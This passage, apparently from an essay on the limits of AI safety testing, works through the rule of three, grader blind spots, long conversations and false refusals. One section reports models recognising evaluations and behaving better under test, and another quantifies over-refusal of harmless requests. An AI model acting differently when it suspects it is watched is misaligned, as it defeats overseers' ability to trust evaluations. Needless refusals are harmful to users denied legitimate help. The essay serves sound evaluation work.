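How little they are worth follows from a short calculation. Suppose a system fails at a true rate *p*, and that each test is an independent sample of its behaviour. The chance that *n* tests in a row find nothing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, set this chance to 5 percent:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

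For small *p*, the solution is close to *p* = 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Tests without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate | Bad replies in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 100,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

If a chatbot gives a million replies a day, 3,000 clean tests are compatible with 1,000 bad replies a day. The real number may be far lower, or even zero. But if it were 1,000, about one in 20 sets of 3,000 tests would still find no bad replies.

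Even a low rate of harmful replies can affect many people in rare but serious situations. Bentley et al. (2026) cite OpenAI's report that about 1.2 million people a week indicate a suicide plan or intent in conversations with ChatGPT. If each of them got one reply and 0.1 percent of the replies were cruel or dangerous, 1,200 people a week would receive one. The message that told Vidhay Reddy to die could have been as rare as one in ten million, and ruling out a message that rare would take 30 million clean tests.

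One failure in 3,000 tests raises the highest plausible failure rate only from 0.1 percent to about 0.16 percent. If a company fixes that failure and gets a clean result on the same 3,000 prompts, it still needs to test new prompts before it can claim the lower rate, because it has adjusted the system to the old ones.

The prompts must also be independent, which is hard to achieve when a program writes them. If the library company makes 3,000 prompts by putting 100 different names into 30 questions, and the names make no difference, it has in effect run only 30 tests. If names or groups do make a difference, the company will want a separate result for each group. With 3,000 good prompts spread evenly over 30 groups, each group gets 100, and after a clean result a failure rate of up to 3 percent is still possible in any group.

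All these limits apply only to requests like those in the test. If the 3,000 clean results all came from questions about opening hours, they would be no evidence of how the assistant describes a visitor with dementia. OpenAI gives a similar warning about a test in which GPT-6 Astra never attacked computers it had no permission to touch, writing that this result "does not establish that Astra would respect every authorization boundary in real-world settings".

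Developers can reduce this problem by drawing on real use. OpenAI's July 2026 card for GPT-5.6 included forecasts of forbidden content based on simulated deployment. Most safety tests in mental health use small sets of invented messages, so Stamatis and colleagues (2026) ran four published test sets and also examined more than 20,000 real conversations with a chatbot built for mental health support. Stamatis works for Slingshot AI, which has a commercial interest in the subject. Real conversations provide realistic wording, but they are available only after some version of the product is in use, and the people whom users talk about are still not there to object.

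### Graders with the raters' blind spots

The calculation also holds only if the grader recognises every failure. If it catches only half of them, a clean run of 3,000 tests is consistent with a true failure rate of up to 0.2 percent. If it catches one in five, the limit is 0.5 percent, or 5,000 bad replies in a million.

An automated grader is likely to miss some kinds of offence more than others. If it was trained on majority votes, it will tend to pass whatever the majority passed, including jokes that most members of the mocked group found offensive. It may catch nearly every slur and still miss flattering stereotypes and indirect insults. Using a second AI model to check the first may not help if both were trained on similar text. If the first offers "just do it for them" as kind advice about older visitors, the second may well grade it as kind too.

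Even a grader that applies its rules perfectly will pass a hurtful reply that breaks none of them. In mental health tests, AI graders have rated replies more generously than clinicians did and missed dangers that the clinicians noticed.

Developers do find some of these faults. In December 2025 OpenAI attributed part of a drop in GPT-5.2's score on one safety test to problems with the grader. The company has also found that HealthBench, a test of health advice, can reward long answers because they have more chances to include something on the grader's list. Before OpenAI adjusted for length, GPT-5.5 beat the newer GPT-5.6 Sol by 58.4 to 55.6. When it adjusted the scores for the same answers, GPT-5.6 Sol was slightly ahead, by 57.0 to 56.5.

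The most direct way to check an automated grader is to have people from the affected groups grade a few hundred of the same replies, then compare the two sets of grades for each group. This costs much less than having people grade everything. It works only if the sample includes enough difficult replies, because people and graders will agree on almost all the routine ones, such as directions to the reading room.

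### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave better when it detects that it is being tested. OpenAI looks for signs of this in a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers, and counts cases in which the model reasons about how it will be graded, rewarded or monitored instead of only doing the task. In September 2026 the company revised the GPT-6 Astra card to stress that it measures such reasoning only where the model has written it down, so the count could miss cases in which a model takes the test into account without mentioning it.

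Models seem to be getting better at recognising tests. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on OpenAI's November card, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing it was being tested than GPT-6 Astra had. He thinks it is safe to assume that later Astra models will always know unless OpenAI changes course, but this is a forecast. Also, if a model writes that it suspects a test, that does not prove it changed its behaviour.

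A clean result could be much weaker evidence if the model recognises tests and behaves better in them. Suppose a model shows no failures in 3,000 tests, but it recognises nine in ten of them and always behaves perfectly when it does. Only the other 300 tests provide information about its ordinary behaviour, so the highest plausible failure rate rises from 0.1 to 1 percent. If the grader also misses half the failures, that rate rises to 2 percent, or 20,000 bad replies in a million.

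It is unclear how much models' ability to recognise tests affects offensive outputs. OpenAI mainly worries about models that cheat, deceive or evade restrictions, and a model might have no reason to hide a clumsy stereotype that it does not recognise as one. Tests are probably easiest to recognise when the prompt is crude, such as a demand for a racist joke. A request to shorten a hospital letter looks the same in a test as in real life if the letter is realistic. Tests built from ordinary work are therefore harder to recognise, and they are also better suited to finding harm that nobody requested.

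### Replies without their context

Many tests judge one reply at a time, so they can miss outputs that are degrading only when compared with other replies or read in the context of a long conversation. For example, a grader who saw Google's advice about being alone with an African would also have needed the answer about a Briton to see the insult.

Both companies now test long conversations, but not for every kind of harm. In OpenAI's standard tests, the grader checks only the last reply. In its simulated conversations about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, the grader checks every reply, and each reply affects what the simulated user says next. Those three subjects would not include a chatbot that becomes contemptuous partway through a long homework session.

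Many conversations can contain a violation even when nearly all individual messages are acceptable. OpenAI reports the share of the model's messages that follow policy. If 99 percent did and each conversation had 50 of them, about 40 percent of conversations would include at least one violation, assuming that violations occurred independently. Violations probably cluster in a few conversations, which would lower that figure but put more violations in each of those conversations.

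People also differ in what hurts them. The SIM-VAIL study tests chatbots on simulated users with different psychological vulnerabilities. In comments published by the University of Oxford, lead author Veith Weilnhammer concluded that "safety cannot be captured by a single overall score", because it depends on who the user is and how the conversation develops. An average score could improve while replies to one kind of vulnerable person got worse.

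The product built around a model also affects its replies. Anthropic found that safety instructions in the system prompt of claude.ai, its own chat website, improved Mythos 5.1's replies to harmful requests. In June 2026 it had reported that some replies about suicide and self-harm had become worse in Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and that changes to the same system prompt had largely fixed this. Another company that builds a library assistant or a photo app on such a model writes its own system prompt, so it cannot assume that the claude.ai scores apply to its product and has to run the tests again.

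Automated tests, like most of the measures that Rismani and colleagues collected, assess a model or its outputs. They are easier to reuse than a test of how a librarian and a visitor react to a reply, but testers have to guess what that reaction would be.

### False refusals

The easiest way to get a clean result is to build a system that refuses anything risky. Such a system may also refuse harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones, an error called false refusal. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) tests for this with 250 safe prompts that contain alarming words, such as a question about how to kill a Python process (stop a running program). It also includes 200 unsafe prompts, so a model cannot get a good result by agreeing to everything.

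False refusals often affect the people a filter is meant to protect. *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2018) examined comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. The word "gay" appeared in about 3 percent of the toxic comments but only 0.5 percent of all comments, because people often used it as an insult. If a tenth of all comments were toxic, 60 percent of those containing the word were toxic (0.1 × 3 ÷ 0.5). A filter trained on these comments could treat the word itself as a sign of abuse and flag a man for writing that he was gay.

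Lists of forbidden words have a cruder version of this fault. Harvey and colleagues point out that such lists also catch people who have reclaimed a slur and use it among themselves, which can silence or erase the group. If the library company responded to its failed tests by banning all mention of age and disability, the assistant would stop belittling deaf visitors but would also be unable to tell them which room has a hearing loop.

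A refusal can hurt as well as inconvenience. A teenager who asks for help with a letter telling his parents that he is gay, and is told that the subject is inappropriate, may well feel humiliated. Someone who wants to talk about her dead husband and is given only a helpline number may feel unwelcome even when talking to software. OpenAI partly allows for this in its tests by also checking whether a model adds excessive or needlessly judgmental warnings to its answers.

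Suppose a chatbot gets a million requests a day, of which 1,000 are harmful, and the company can choose between two filters.

| | Strict filter | Lenient filter |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests blocked | 950 (95%) | 800 (80%) |
| Harmless requests blocked | 19,980 (2%) | 1,998 (0.2%) |

The strict filter stops 150 more harmful requests but wrongly refuses about 18,000 more harmless ones, or about 120 for each harmful request stopped. That trade-off is worthwhile if the harmful requests are for fake nudes of classmates, but probably not if they are for rude limericks. A company can therefore justify different filters for different harms, but a test cannot determine how many false refusals are acceptable to prevent one insult.

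System cards report harmful replies and false refusals separately, which leaves this judgement open. Anthropic reported in July 2026 that Claude Opus 5 had kept a high rate of harmless replies to harmful requests and one of the lowest rates of false refusal among recent models. OpenAI claims that GPT-6 Astra improved on both measures, so developers do not always have to sacrifice one for the other. Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests but handled harmful ones somewhat worse than Anthropic's other recent models.

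An average false refusal rate, like a majority vote, can hide unfairness to a minority. If a model refuses 50 of 10,000 harmless prompts, its false refusal rate is 0.5 percent. But if 20 of those refusals come from the 200 prompts about gay relationships, the rate for those prompts is 10 percent, compared with 0.3 percent for the rest.

A team can test for offence and false refusals together by writing pairs of prompts that differ only in the group they mention. It might ask for a wedding invitation for two men, then one for a man and a woman, and repeat each request many times. If the model refuses the first request more often or adds a warning to it, the team has found a false refusal or something close to one. If the model writes both invitations but includes a joke about the couple only in the first, a grader that saw that invitation alone might pass it.
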